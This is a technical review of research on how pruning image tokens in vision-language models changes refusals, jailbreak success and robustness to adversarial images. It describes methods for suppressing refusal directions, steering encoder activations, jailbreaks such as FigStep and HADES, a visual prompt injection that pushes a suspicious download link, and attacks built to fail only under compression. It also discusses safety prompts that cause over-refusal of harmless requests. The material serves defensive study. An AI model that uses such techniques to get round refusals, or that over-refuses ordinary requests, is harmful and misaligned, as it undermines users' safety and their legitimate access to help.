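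Multiplying the weights in layers 16 to 29 by 1.2 increased the number of harmless requests that the model refused from 33 to 49. Scaling only the first half of these layers raised it to 39, and scaling only the second half raised it to 44, so the influence on refusals seems to be spread over many layers.

If Qwen2.5-VL works similarly, pruning at layer 2 or layer 13 removes visual tokens before the refusal signal is strongest. The model can then still refuse, as long as the text tokens have already absorbed enough of the request. This is an inference from one model to another, and nobody has traced the refusal signal in Qwen2.5-VL with and without pruning.

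*When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) examines what visual information remains when a model declines to answer. Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.6 and Phi-3-Vision were given harmless questions about photographs, first normally and then with an instruction to abstain if the answer was uncertain or not visible. With that instruction, Qwen3-VL abstained on 32% of the questions from VQAv2.

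The image's influence was measured by corrupting it and recording how much the model's score for the first word of its original response changed. Corrupting the image still changed this score when the models abstained. Because the first word in those cases is part of the abstention, this result shows that the image affected the decision to abstain, but it doesn't show that the model still had the answer.

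Their intervention is better evidence that the model often had the visual information it needed. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal states when it abstained and when it answered, known as a refusal direction, and subtracted it during inference. On VQAv2, Qwen3-VL's abstentions fell from 32% to 9%, while correct answers rose by 18 points and wrong ones by only 5.

The results on POPE are much less convincing. Qwen3-VL's abstentions fell from 56% to 1%, but correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong answers by 30, which is about what guessing would produce on yes-or-no questions.

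The intervention worked best in later layers. In Qwen3-VL, the internal states for abstaining and answering separated from the middle layers onward, while in Phi-3-Vision they largely overlapped throughout. Pruning could therefore affect refusal differently in the two models, even if it removed the same visual information.

Refusal can also depend on processing before the language model. In *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*, Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026) changed the activations inside the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B by strengthening or reversing the direction that separates unsafe images from safe ones. Doing this in encoder layers 7 to 10 moved the refusal rate on unsafe images from 84% to as low as 6% or as high as 96%. But at the highest setting the model also refused 88% of the safe images, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm.

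The effect almost vanished when Karamat and colleagues changed only the encoder's summary token and the first ten patches. The information that influences refusal therefore seems to be spread across many image tokens. If so, a pruning method could keep every patch that shows the harmful object and still weaken the refusal by removing other tokens that carry this information. They didn't prune any tokens, so this remains untested.

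### Why no single layer has been identified

In the same vision encoder, activations at layer 20 clearly separated safe from unsafe images, but changing activations along the separating direction in layers 18 to 20 hardly affected refusals. A layer can therefore contain information about harm without controlling what the model does with it. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites several other studies with similar findings, including evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. It also cites work suggesting that refusal involves several directions, which would make a single point of control less likely.

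Pruning experiments alone can't identify the point where refusal forms. Removing a token at layer 13 affects every later layer, so a change in refusals could arise anywhere from layer 13 to the end of the model. The best pruning layer also depends on how much of the request has already passed from the image tokens to the text tokens, which could vary with the size of the lettering or the wording of the prompt. *SafePTR* finds models most vulnerable to harmful tokens at layers 7 and 8 in LLaVA-1.5 and layers 4 and 5 in DeepSeek-VL2. Removing those tokens helps at these layers, but refusal may form at other layers.

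The studies also used different models and measured different things. To connect their findings, researchers could run Qwen2.5-VL on the same SafeBench questions with no pruning, pruning at layer 2 and pruning at layer 13, and record the refusal signal at every layer. They could then copy the text tokens' internal states from the unpruned run into the run pruned at layer 2, one layer at a time. The earliest layer where this restored the refusals would be the depth by which the text tokens held enough information from the image for the model to refuse.

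## Defenses that remove, restore or reweight tokens

Refusals depend on which tokens a model loses and at what depth, so developers can make those choices with safety in mind. Safety-Aware Pruning and a method by Gu and colleagues are designed to make a pruned model safer while still saving computation. SafePTR and Dynamic Token Reweighting edit tokens only to stop jailbreaks, and they slow the model slightly.

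### How Safety-Aware Pruning works

Wang and colleagues think pruning shifts attention onto harmful content, so they built Safety-Aware Pruning as an add-on for existing pruning methods. In their main experiments, it starts from the 144 image tokens that LLaVA-1.5 keeps at a 75% pruning rate.

It first gives each kept token a harm score:

$$h_i = \left(\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} a_{t,i}\right)\bigl(1 - \cos(v_i, v_{safe})\bigr)$$

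The first factor is the average attention that image token $i$ receives from the text tokens. In the second, $v_{safe}$ is the model's internal state for the safety instruction "Please answer this question safely and accurately". The researchers compute this state once and reuse it. A token scores highly if the text tokens attend to it strongly and its representation points away from $v_{safe}$. The method treats the ten highest-scoring tokens as harmful.

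Next, it replaces the 10% of kept tokens that the original pruning method ranked lowest (about 14) with randomly chosen discarded tokens, so the total stays at 144.

Finally, while the model generates its answer, the method cuts the attention on each of the ten harmful tokens by 60% and divides the removed attention equally among the restored tokens. If the harmful tokens held 30% of the attention, they would now hold 12%, and each of the 14 restored tokens would gain about 1.3 percentage points. The method does this separately for each attention head in every layer (a head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel).

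| Pruning method | Attack success rate | With Safety-Aware Pruning | Usefulness | With Safety-Aware Pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRIM | 62.3% | 50.2% | 63.8 | 63.4 |
| HiPrune | 59.8% | 48.6% | 63.3 | 64.2 |
| PruMerge | 61.9% | 44.8% | 61.1 | 61.2 |
| FasterVLM | 63.2% | 47.6% | 64.3 | 64.0 |
| FitPrune | 63.1% | 48.6% | 64.3 | 62.9 |

These are averages over the same three safety benchmarks and four usefulness benchmarks as before. With the defense, all five pruned models had lower attack success rates than the unpruned model's 54.0%, but almost half of the attacks still worked. The defense must therefore do more than undo the effect of pruning. Moving attention might also make an unpruned LLaVA-1.5 safer, but Wang and colleagues don't report that test.

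### Which parts of it matter

Wang and colleagues tested the restoring of tokens and the moving of attention separately, using TRIM.

| Version | MM-SafetyBench attack success | FigStep attack success | MMBench score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRIM alone | 65.9% | 62.2% | 66.9 |
| Restoring tokens only | 63.9% | 59.2% | 66.8 |
| Moving attention only | 53.6% | 50.4% | 63.2 |
| Both | 52.8% | 47.8% | 67.3 |

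Nearly all of the safety gain comes from moving attention. On its own, restoring tokens lowers attack success by only 2 or 3 points, and it seems mainly to protect usefulness. This small effect is only weak evidence against the idea that losing background makes pruned models less safe, because the method restores only about 14 of the 432 discarded tokens.

It's also unclear how much the safety instruction helps find harmful tokens. Image tokens generally lie far from text tokens, so the second factor of the score may be similar for all of them. The method would then mostly pick the tokens that get the most attention, harmful or not. Wang and colleagues tried three other safety instructions, and no attack success rate moved more than 3 points from the default. They conclude that the instructions all capture the same safe region of the model's internal states. Using an unrelated instruction,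 such as one about the weather, would have been a better test, and so would ranking tokens by attention alone.

Raising the number of tokens treated as harmful from 10 to 30 lowered attack success to 47.4% on MM-SafetyBench and 42.8% on FigStep, but it also lowered the MMBench score from 67.3 to 59.0. At 20 tokens, the score had already fallen to 60.3. A developer using a different model would probably have to tune the number of tokens again.

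The defense raised latency only slightly, from 55.9 milliseconds with TRIM alone to 57.2, compared with 94.3 for the unpruned model. Wang and colleagues also tried adding LlavaGuard, a separate model that filters inputs and outputs, to TRIM. It gave similar protection (51.6% on MM-SafetyBench and 49.4% on FigStep) but took 160 milliseconds, which more than cancels the time saved by pruning. Using both defenses lowered the rates to 41.1% and 35.8% and took 162 milliseconds.

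### The 62% reduction

Wang and colleagues claim that Safety-Aware Pruning reduces attack success by up to 62%. This is a drop of about 62 percentage points, from 72.0% to 10.3%, for FasterVLM on MM-SafetyBench, or a relative reduction of 86%. The version described above only lowered the rate to 54.6%. To reach 10.3%, the researchers also applied the same steps to the tokens of the user's text.

This version also lowered attack success on the other benchmarks, to 8.2% on FigStep and 15.4% on JailBreakV-28K with TRIM. But Wang and colleagues report no usefulness scores for it, and these are badly needed to check whether the model still follows instructions. A FigStep prompt is short, and the words that receive the most attention may well be the ones that tell the model to fill in the list. If the model stops following that instruction, the attack fails even though the model hasn't detected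 anything harmful. Wang and colleagues also don't explain which text tokens the method restores, given that TRIM and FasterVLM discard only image tokens.

### Pruning poorly matched tokens

Gu and colleagues use their pruning method as the defense. It removes the image tokens that the later part of the text attends to least. With the layer and pruning rate chosen for each benchmark, it raised the average refuse-to-answer rate from 20.4% to 33.7% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 15.5% to 24.4% on LLaVA-OneVision. The harmless output rates also rose, to 50.1% and 32.8% respectively. On LLaVA-OneVision, average pooling, which doesn't rank tokens, reached a refuse-to-answer rate of 21.3% and a harmless output rate of 31.9%, so the ranking may contribute little on that model.

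A deployed system can't choose its pruning layer to suit an attack it hasn't seen, so Gu and colleagues also tried pruning at layer 14 for both models on every benchmark. The table gives refuse-to-answer rates.

| Model and benchmark | All tokens | Pruned at layer 14 | Pruned at the chosen layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL, SafeBench | 19.0% | 30.5% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, MM-SafetyBench | 33.7% | 35.6% | 39.5% |
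| Qwen2.5-VL, HADES | 8.5% | Not reported | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, SafeBench | 16.4% | 26.4% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, MM-SafetyBench | 23.3% | 25.2% | 31.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, HADES | 6.7% | Not reported | 11.9% |

Most of the improvement on SafeBench remains, but on MM-SafetyBench only about a third remains on Qwen2.5-VL and a quarter on LLaVA-OneVision. The most important result missing from the table is HADES, where Qwen2.5-VL improved the most. The useful layers for HADES ended at layer 12, so pruning at layer 14 might achieve little there.

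Unlike Safety-Aware Pruning, this method clearly weakens the model's ability to read text in images. At the SafeBench setting, which removes 75% of the tokens, Qwen2.5-VL's score on OCRBench fell from 861 to 753 out of 1,000. Removing 50% gave an OCRBench score of 827 and a refusal rate of 29.3%, almost as high as the 31.5% at 75%. The milder setting looks better for most purposes. Gu and colleagues consider the loss at 75% acceptable where safety and speed matter more than reading fine text, which would rule out an assistant for scanned documents. At that setting, computation fell from 4.29 to 2.78 trillion operations, and the model wrote its answers about 24% faster.

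They also combined their method with AdaShield, a defense that adds text to the prompt telling the model to check whether the image is safe. AdaShield alone raised Qwen2.5-VL's refusals on SafeBench from 19.0% to 72.0%, while pruning alone added 12.5 points. With both, the model refused 93.8% of the requests. Pruning therefore added about 22 points on top of AdaShield, and the two defenses seem to complement each other. The combination lowered the MME score from 2,295 to 2,200. Pruning alone raised the score slightly, so most of the loss came from AdaShield itself or from adding pruning to it.

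Overcaution could account for a lot of the 93.8%. *SafePTR* argues that safety prompts often make models refuse harmless requests, for example by treating a toy water gun as a real weapon. In its tests, AdaShield lowered LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score from 30.3 to 21.6. SafeBench has no harmless lists, so it can't show whether Qwen2.5-VL has the same problem.

### Removing tokens and putting them back

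SafePTR (Safe Prune-then-Restore) removes tokens for only two layers. In LLaVA-1.5 these are layers 7 and 8, where the researchers found attacks easiest to disrupt. The method compares each token with the model's internal state for a safety instruction, then removes the least similar 10% of the image tokens and the least similar 10% of the user's text tokens.

A parallel branch runs the same two layers with nothing removed. After layer 8, the method uses this branch to put the missing tokens back in their original positions. The later layers then process a full sequence again, so the method doesn't save computation. Inference on LLaVA-1.5 took 3.67 seconds, up from 3.52.

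On FigStep, attack success against LLaVA-1.5 fell from 51.0% to 1.6%. Removing the tokens without restoring them reduced attack success almost as much, to 3.8%, but lowered the MM-Vet score from 30.3 to 24.5. With restoration the score was 32.3, slightly higher than the undefended model's. Restoring the tokens evidently doesn't make the attacks succeed again, perhaps because it is then too late for the text tokens to absorb the harmful content.

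One paper attributes jailbreaks to a tiny share of tokens, about 0.6% in LLaVA-1.5, but its own results make that hard to believe. FigStep attacks still succeeded 39.4% of the time after removal of the 2.5% of tokens least similar to the safety instruction, roughly four times the share identified as harmful. Removing 5% lowered the success rate to 4.2%. Either the similarity ranking misses many of the harmful tokens, or the attacks depend on far more tokens than the paper claims.

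The safety instruction might also act as a prompt. It tells the model to reply "I am sorry" to harmful content, and in the published equations its tokens pass through the same attention layers as the image and the user's question. If the other tokens can attend to it, some of the benefit could come from prompting, as with AdaShield. Prompting probably doesn't explain most of the effect, because the results at 2.5% and 5% were very different even though the instruction was the same.

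Four of the five researchers behind SafePTR also worked on Safety-Aware Pruning, but the later paper doesn't compare the two defenses. On FigStep with LLaVA-1.5, both papers report nearly the same attack success rate without pruning or defense (51.0% and 51.6%). The rate was 1.6% for SafePTR, 47.8% for the image-only version of Safety-Aware Pruning with TRIM, and 8.2% for the version that also edits text. Editing the text seems to account for much of the difference, but the papers used different judges, and SafePTR also removes image tokens, while Safety-Aware Pruning only reduces attention to them.

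Neither paper reports refusal rates for these runs, so some attacks may have failed because the model misunderstood the prompt rather than refused it. SafePTR scores normally on MME and MM-Vet, so it probably doesn't impair the model's general abilities, but the model could still have trouble with FigStep's unusual prompt.

### Lowering the weight of image tokens

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, adjust how strongly each image token counts. They begin with 32 harmless and 32 harmful text prompts and subtract the model's average internal state on the harmful ones from its average on the harmless ones. The result, $d$, points from "harmful" toward "harmless". For each new query, the method gives every image token a weight between 0 and 1, starting at 1, and adjusts the weights $\alpha$ to minimize

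$$L(\alpha) = \frac{f(x(\alpha)) \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert} + \lambda \lVert f(x) - f(x(\alpha)) \rVert_2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's internal state at the end of the original query, and $f(x(\alpha))$ is the same state after the image tokens have been scaled by their weights. The first term falls as the model represents the request as more harmful. The second penalizes large changes to the internal state, so that ordinary questions still get normal answers. The parameter $\lambda$, 0.1 by default, sets the balance between the two terms.

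The reasoning is that a jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless and the right weights can reverse this, while an ordinary question has nothing to reverse. When Jiang and colleagues compared 100 HADES attacks with 100 questions from MM-Vet, the attacks did shift much further toward "harmful". But HADES images also contain lettering and adversarial patterns that MM-Vet photographs mostly lack. Testing harmless requests in the HADES format would show whether the method responds to harm or to the type of image.

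The model then answers using the reweighted tokens in its key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for reuse with each new word. It can also drop the tokens with the lowest weights. Dropping between none and half of the tokens made little difference to safety, and Jiang and colleagues recommend dropping 20%.

The defense stops adjusting the token weights after about four steps, using the AdamW optimizer with a learning rate of 0.01. Taken literally, those settings would change each weight by only about 0.04 in total, so no single token would lose much influence. The protection would then come from many small, coordinated changes across the image rather than from switching off a few bad tokens.

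Reweighting cut the success rate of the strongest HADES attack from 56.9% to 15.9% on a LLaVA model built on Llama 2. AdaShield cut it to 17.6% but was slower on harmless queries, which took 5.24 seconds with AdaShield, 4.01 with reweighting and 3.65 with no defense. Reweighting left the model's MM-Vet recognition score unchanged at 50.3 but lowered its math score from 29.2 to 23.8. On the newer Llama 4 Scout, the attack succeeded 11.2% of the time without a defense and 8.4% with reweighting.

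### Costs and missing tests

| | Safety-Aware Pruning | Gu and colleagues' method | SafePTR | Dynamic Token Reweighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it changes | Swaps about 14 image tokens and moves attention away from ten | Removes up to 75% of image tokens | Removes 10% of image and text tokens for two layers | Lowers image token weights and can drop some tokens |
| Saves computation compared with an unpruned model | Yes | Yes | No | No net saving in the reported times |
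| Internal access needed | Internal states, and attention weights in every layer | Attention weights where it prunes | Internal states | Internal states and gradients |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured in the main experiments | Not measured, but a few examples shown |
| Attackers who know the defense | Not tested | Tested | Not tested in the main experiments | Tested |

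An outside developer can't add any of these defenses to a model available only through an API, although the company running it could. Safety-Aware Pruning also has to edit attention weights directly, so it won't work with fast attention routines that never expose them. Dynamic Token Reweighting is the most demanding because it computes gradients for every query.

All four defenses have scores on general benchmarks, but those benchmarks' questions rarely resemble jailbreaks. The closest thing to a test of overcaution is a pair of examples from Jiang and colleagues that use the same picture of a grenade. With reweighting, the model refused to explain how to make the object but still described it when asked what was in the image. That's the right behavior, and someone should measure how often it happens. Defenses that target a few influential tokens could also fail on harmless questions about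 one tiny object. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) tested this risk for a related masking defense and did not find disproportionate harm.

Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know which pruning method or defense is in use. They argue that adapting to Safety-Aware Pruning would take a lot of resources because there are more than 100 pruning methods, each of which keeps different tokens. This only helps while the choice of method stays secret. An attacker who knew that a system used TRIM would only have to adapt to that method, and might not need to optimize anything. The defense reduces attention to just ten tokens, so an attacker could try writing the request in larger letters or repeating it across the image.

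Gu and colleagues tested an attacker who knew their pruning rule and altered the image's pixels to get around it. Against Qwen2.5-VL, this attack succeeded 12% to 32% of the time, depending on how much the pixels could change, compared with 58% to 66% for attacks on the undefended model. Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test on 50 HADES examples. The adapted images succeeded 68% of the time without the defense and 18% with it, though with so few examples the true rate with the defense could be from about 10% to 31%. Neither test covered an attacker who rearranges the lettering or rewrites the accompanying prompt to get around the defense.

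## Whether pruning removes adversarial patterns or keeps them

An adversarial pattern is a small change to an image's pixels that an attacker computes to alter the model's output. Researchers usually limit how far each color value can move on its scale of 0 to 255, so a limit of 16/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to 16. In a typical jailbreak, the user types the harmful request and the pattern only makes the model more willing to comply. Pruning image tokens doesn't remove the typed request, so a drop in attack success is easier to interpret for these attacks than for FigStep, where the model may have failed to read the request in the image.

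Pruning removes a pattern only if the tokens that carry it rank low. If $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ the pattern and $A$ the set of tokens it acts through, the part that survives is

$$A \cap V_{keep}(x + \delta)$$

The kept set also depends on $\delta$, so a pattern can change which tokens survive as well as what they contain. For example, a pattern in a patch of blank sky might be pruned along with the sky, or it might raise the sky's ranking enough to displace tokens that show the subject of the photograph.

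### Refusals on perturbed images

Gu and colleagues tested their pruning method on jailbreak images with adversarial patterns of four strengths. Qwen2.5-VL refused 90% to 93% of the requests with all its image tokens and 97% to 99% after pruning. This is weak evidence that pruning removed the patterns. They were computed for an older model, Qwen2-VL, and may hardly have worked on the newer one, since the unpruned model refused 92.3% of requests under the smallest limit on pixel changes and 93.3% with no limit. The percentages are all multiples of 1/104, so there were probably 104 requests per setting and a gain of only four to nine refusals. Gu and colleagues also didn't test unperturbed images, which might have shown the same gain.

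They also transferred images from another attack, FORCE, to Qwen2.5-VL. Pruning with either their own method or FastV reduced attack success from 11% to zero on one set of harmful requests and from 2.7% to zero on another. FastV doesn't make this model more cautious in general, since it had eliminated the model's refusals on FigStep images. It seems more likely that pruning disrupted the adversarial pattern, although this attack was also weak without pruning.

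The best evidence that pruning removes adversarial patterns comes from patterns computed for Qwen2.5-VL itself. They succeeded more than half the time on the full model, but only 4% to 14% of the time on the pruned model when the attacker ignored the pruning rule. The tests of defenses showed a higher success rate when the attacker took the rule into account, so part of the protection depends on the attacker not planning for pruning. Gu and colleagues didn't test random pruning here, so it's unclear whether their choice of tokens mattered or whether removing almost any large group of tokens would have worked.

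### Attacks that depend on a few tokens

*Localization then Neutralization* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines where in an image the influence of a visual prompt injection lies. In this kind of attack, an image makes the model produce what the attacker wants instead of what the user asked for. In one example, a user asks for multiplication exercises and the model replies with an invitation to download a guide from a suspicious website.

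In one experiment, researchers replaced a short run of neighboring image tokens with zeros, measured how often the attack still worked, and then moved the window along the sequence. Attack success barely changed at most positions but dropped sharply at a few narrow ones, so the attack depended on those tokens and not on most of the others. The published plots cover three images on Qwen2-VL, including one jailbreak.

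Their defense, Gradient Token Masking, finds such tokens without knowing what the attacker wants. It gives image token $j$ the score

$$s_j = \bigl\lVert \nabla_{e_j} \lVert h \rVert_2 \bigr\rVert_2$$

where $e_j$ is the token's vector and $h$ is the last-layer internal state from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. The score measures how much the size of $h$ would change if the token changed slightly. The method sets the highest-scoring 5% of tokens to zero, which would be about 29 of LLaVA-1.5's 576, and then lets the model answer.

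| Attack | Success without defense | Success with masking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection, Qwen2-VL | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| Prompt injection, Phi-3-Vision | 99.1% | 1.6% |
| Prompt injection, LLaVA-1.5 | 99.6% | 1.3% |
| Jailbreak images, no pixel limit | 97.3% | 0.9% |
| Combined image and text jailbreak, BAP | 30.9% | 20.9% |
| Combined image and text jailbreak, UMK | 98.2% | 24.6% |
| Combined image and text jailbreak, JPS | 99.1% | 10.0% |

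Masking had almost no effect on MM-Vet scores and raised the average response time from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds. It was less effective when the attack also changed the text, likely because it edits only image tokens. It was also less effective when the attacker's intended output began with the same word as the model's normal answer, where attacks still succeeded 24.6% of the time.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove that their score ranks tokens in nearly the same order as the attack's objective would. However, the proof assumes that the direction driving the rest of the harmful answer already lines up with $h$, which is a large part of what needs to be shown. They leave attackers who adapt to the defense for future work.

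Gradient Token Masking removes the tokens with the most influence on $h$, whereas ordinary pruning is meant to keep the most important tokens. If the tokens that carry an attack also receive high attention, FastV or FasterVLM would keep them and discard harmless ones. But influence on $h$ isn't the same as attention, and there seems to be no published test of how much the two rankings overlap.

If an attack depends on a few specific tokens, even random pruning should usually break it. Suppose the attack fails if any one of five tokens is missing. At a 75% pruning rate, the chance that all five remain is about $0.25^5$, or 0.1%. A ranking method would break the same attack only if at least one of the five ranked low enough to be pruned. Comparing random pruning with FastV on these images would be an easy way to test whether ranking protects the pattern.

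### Patterns that survive heavy pruning

Other adversarial images keep most of their effect after pruning. In *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues computed patterns that made unpruned models answer ordinary questions wrongly, then tested the same images with FastV keeping only 20% of the image tokens. The table shows the models' accuracy.

| Model and benchmark | Clean, all tokens | Clean, pruned | Perturbed, all tokens | Perturbed, pruned |
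| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA, POPE | 97.8% | 88.4% | 12.1% | 12.7% |
| LLaVA, TextVQA | 88.2% | 74.3% | 13.1% | 19.6% |
| LLaVA, MME | 87.1% | 83.6% | 47.1% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, POPE | 95.5% | 82.0% | 14.7% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, TextVQA | 91.4% | 66.6% | 32.6% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, MME | 90.9% | 74.5% | 20.5% | 32.7% |

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues remark that compression often weakens these attacks. That's true when the loss is measured relative to each model's clean accuracy, but pruning restored very little of the accuracy lost to the attack. Even in the best case, Qwen2.5-VL on MME, accuracy under attack rose from 20.5% to 32.7%, while the pruned model scored 74.5% on clean images. POPE asks yes-or-no questions, so a model that had lost the relevant information and was guessing should score around 50%. LLaVA scored 12.7% on POPE with four fifths of the tokens removed,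 which means the adversarial pattern was still reversing most of its answers.

Pruning nearly stopped the jailbreak patterns but not these, possibly because a jailbreak or prompt injection has to steer the model toward a particular kind of output, and losing a few tokens can prevent that. With these patterns, any wrong answer counts as a success, so a fragment may be enough. The studies also differ in pruning method and depth, and in the attack used, and nobody has tested both kinds of pattern on the same pruned model.

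### Why noise does more damage after pruning

Pruning can also make a model more sensitive to non-adversarial changes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to POPE images and pruned LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL after the second layer, keeping 10% to 100% of the tokens. The fewer tokens the models kept, the more accuracy they lost to the same noise. In a run with LLaVA and FastV, noise lowered accuracy by about 2 points with all tokens and 9 points with 20% of them.

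Noise might lower accuracy by changing the ranking, so that the method keeps the wrong tokens, or by corrupting the content of the tokens that survive. To separate these explanations, the researchers ran the noisy image but made the pruning method keep the tokens it would have chosen for the clean image. Accuracy recovered most of the way to the clean level, so the tokens were evidently still usable despite the noise, and most of the damage came from keeping the wrong ones.

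This happens because pruning uses a cutoff. Without pruning, noise that slightly lowers the attention on an important patch slightly reduces its contribution, and later layers can still attend to it. With pruning, the same noise can move the patch from just above the threshold $\gamma_K$ to just below it, which removes its whole contribution. Many tokens near the threshold may have almost the same score, so very little noise can reorder them. As the noise grew stronger, fewer of the 100 top-ranked tokens stayed in the top 100, and more of the bottom 100 entered it.

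The size of the effect varies a lot. On TextVQA, which requires reading, noise lowered LLaVA's score by 13 points without pruning and 11 points with it, so pruning did not add to the loss. Noise may blur lettering enough that the choice of tokens matters less. Averaged over the models, benchmarks and pruning methods tested, noise removed 2.4 percentage points more of the original accuracy with pruning than without. Unstable ranking looks like the main cause of the extra damage on POPE, but random noise usually does little extra damage.

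The repair can't be used in practice either, because it requires the clean image. A system that receives a noisy photograph can't determine which tokens it would have kept without the noise.

### Exchanging kept and discarded tokens

In *Still There, No Longer Seen*, Li and colleagues tested how token choice contributes to failures in LLaVA-1.5 with VisionZip, a compression method that keeps the tokens with the most attention individually and merges the rest into a few summary tokens. They collected perturbed images that the model handled correctly with all its tokens but incorrectly after compression. For each image, they swapped 7.5% of the individually kept tokens (two to 12, depending on how many the model kept) for discarded ones and ran the model again, leaving the image and the number of tokens unchanged.

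| How they chose the swap | Failures corrected |
| --- | --- |
| Both sides at random | 17.4% |
| Helpful tokens in, random tokens out | 33.4% |
| Random tokens in, unhelpful tokens out | 28.0% |
| Helpful tokens in, unhelpful tokens out | 42.0% |

These runs differed only in which tokens the model received, so that difference must explain the guided swap's 25-point advantage over the random one. Removing unhelpful tokens also had an effect of its own. Some of the tokens that the method kept seem to have been misleading, as well as taking up space.

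The guided swap isn't a defense, because Li and colleagues used the known correct answer to decide which tokens were helpful. This could also inflate the 42%. On a yes-or-no question, the new tokens might flip the model to the right answer by favoring "yes", without restoring the relevant part of the image. Random swaps corrected about one failure in six, which suggests that the model was already close to switching its answer in many of these cases.

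Restoring a discarded token helped most when the perturbation had changed its content least. Choosing helpful tokens to restore corrected 20.5 points more failures in the third of cases with the least-changed tokens, and 10.3 points more in the third with the most-changed tokens. This difference nearly vanished when the model kept 64 tokens, so it is only a tendency. Still, it fits the noise experiment in that the ranking can fail even when the discarded evidence is good.

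If unstable ranking causes these failures, a steadier ranking should reduce them. Li and colleagues tested this by ranking the tokens in four copies of the image, three of them shifted by seven pixels, and keeping the tokens with the best average rank. The rate of failures that occurred only after compression fell from 18.2% to 3.4%. When the attacker planned for the averaging, the rate fell only from 17.0% to 12.7%.

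### Deliberate attacks on token selection

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression* (ICML 2026) finds that CAGE, an attack designed to account for compression, lowers accuracy more than attacks designed for the full set of tokens. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues show that an attacker can exploit the token ranking to make a model fail mainly when pruning is on. Li and colleagues show that the attacker doesn't need to know which compression method the system uses. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar attack, FATA, that barely lowers accuracy when the model keeps all tokens.

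These studies measure whether a model answers ordinary questions about images correctly, and none of them measures refusal. A bad ranking that makes a model overlook a traffic light would not necessarily make it explain how to commit fraud. The shifted ranking could make refusals more or less likely, depending on which tokens it discards.

In a rare test of refusal with such images, Gu and colleagues applied CAGE to Qwen2.5-VL on GQA's photographs and the FigStep images.

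| Method | GQA accuracy, clean | GQA accuracy, perturbed | FigStep refusals, clean | FigStep refusals, perturbed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tokens | 60.3% | 39.2% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| FastV | 56.5% | 35.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Gu and colleagues' method | 60.5% | 39.7% | 27.6% | 29.8% |

Accuracy fell by about 21 points in all three cases, so pruning neither removed the adversarial pattern nor made it worse. Refusals changed by less than 3 points, which could be chance with about 500 questions. An attack can therefore greatly reduce a model's accuracy while hardly affecting its refusals. But CAGE isn't designed to suppress refusals, and an attack with that aim might suppress them much more.

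### Testing each input with and without pruning

A developer who tests only the unpruned model can miss failures that appear after deployment. Yan and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on questions it had answered correctly with clean images and all tokens. With FATA's perturbed images, the model got 5.3% of them wrong before compression and another 23.3% wrong only after it. Some of that 23.3% might have failed after compression even with clean images, and a stricter measure that excludes those cases gives 22.1%.

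Li and colleagues use this kind of control when counting compression-specific failures. They include a perturbed input only if the model handles the clean version correctly both with and without compression, so each input needs four runs. For a harmful request, the correct response would be a refusal, and comparing the four runs would show what caused the model to comply.

| Clean, all tokens | Clean, pruned | Perturbed, all tokens | Perturbed, pruned | Likely cause of compliance |
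| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses | Complies | Any result | Any result | Pruning alone |
| Refuses | Refuses | Complies | Complies | The pattern, which survives pruning |
| Refuses | Refuses | Complies | Refuses | The pattern, which pruning disrupts |
| Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Complies | The pattern and pruning together |

Only the last row is a compression-specific failure by Li and colleagues' definition, and a safety evaluation that reported only that row could be badly misleading. Qwen2.5-VL with FastV refused none of the clean FigStep requests, so no input would qualify for the count and the evaluation would report no failures. A safety evaluation therefore also needs to report the first row.

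Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect. For example, if a model refuses 100 of 500 requests without pruning and 80 with pruning, the refusal rate drops by 4 points. Treating the two runs as separate samples gives this difference a standard error of about 2.4 points, so it could be chance. If paired records show that 30 requests went from refusal to compliance and 10 went the other way, the standard error is about 1.3 points, and the drop is hard to dismiss as chance. The researchers already have the data for this comparison because they run the same questions under every method.

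Tests should use the same pruning rate as the deployed system, which may vary. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out that some systems prune more when they are busy, so the same image could be refused when load is low and answered when it is high. Testers would then have to repeat the pruned runs at each rate the system can reach.

For requests in the last row, a further run could borrow from the noise experiment by pruning the perturbed image but keeping the tokens that the method chose for the clean one. If this restored the refusal, the pattern had worked by changing which tokens survived, and a steadier ranking might prevent it. If the model still complied, the kept tokens would carry enough of the pattern to cause compliance on their own.

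## Whether the wording of a question can steer what is pruned

Altering an image's pixels can change which tokens are pruned. With text-guided pruning, rewording the question might change this too, even if the image stays the same. A question about a harmless object could cause the tokens showing a weapon in the background to be pruned, and the model might then fail to mention the weapon or to refuse a request that involves it. Vision-centric pruning doesn't have this weakness, because it scores tokens without using the question.

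### One image, two questions

*ZSPAPRUNE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the simplest text-guided scores. It averages the vectors of all the words in the prompt and scores each image token by its cosine similarity to that average. A different question gives a different average, so the ranking of the image tokens can change.

Suppose a photograph of a living room has four regions and pruning keeps two of them. The table uses made-up scores.

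| Region | Text-guided, question about the dog | Text-guided, question about the whole scene | Vision-centric, either question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
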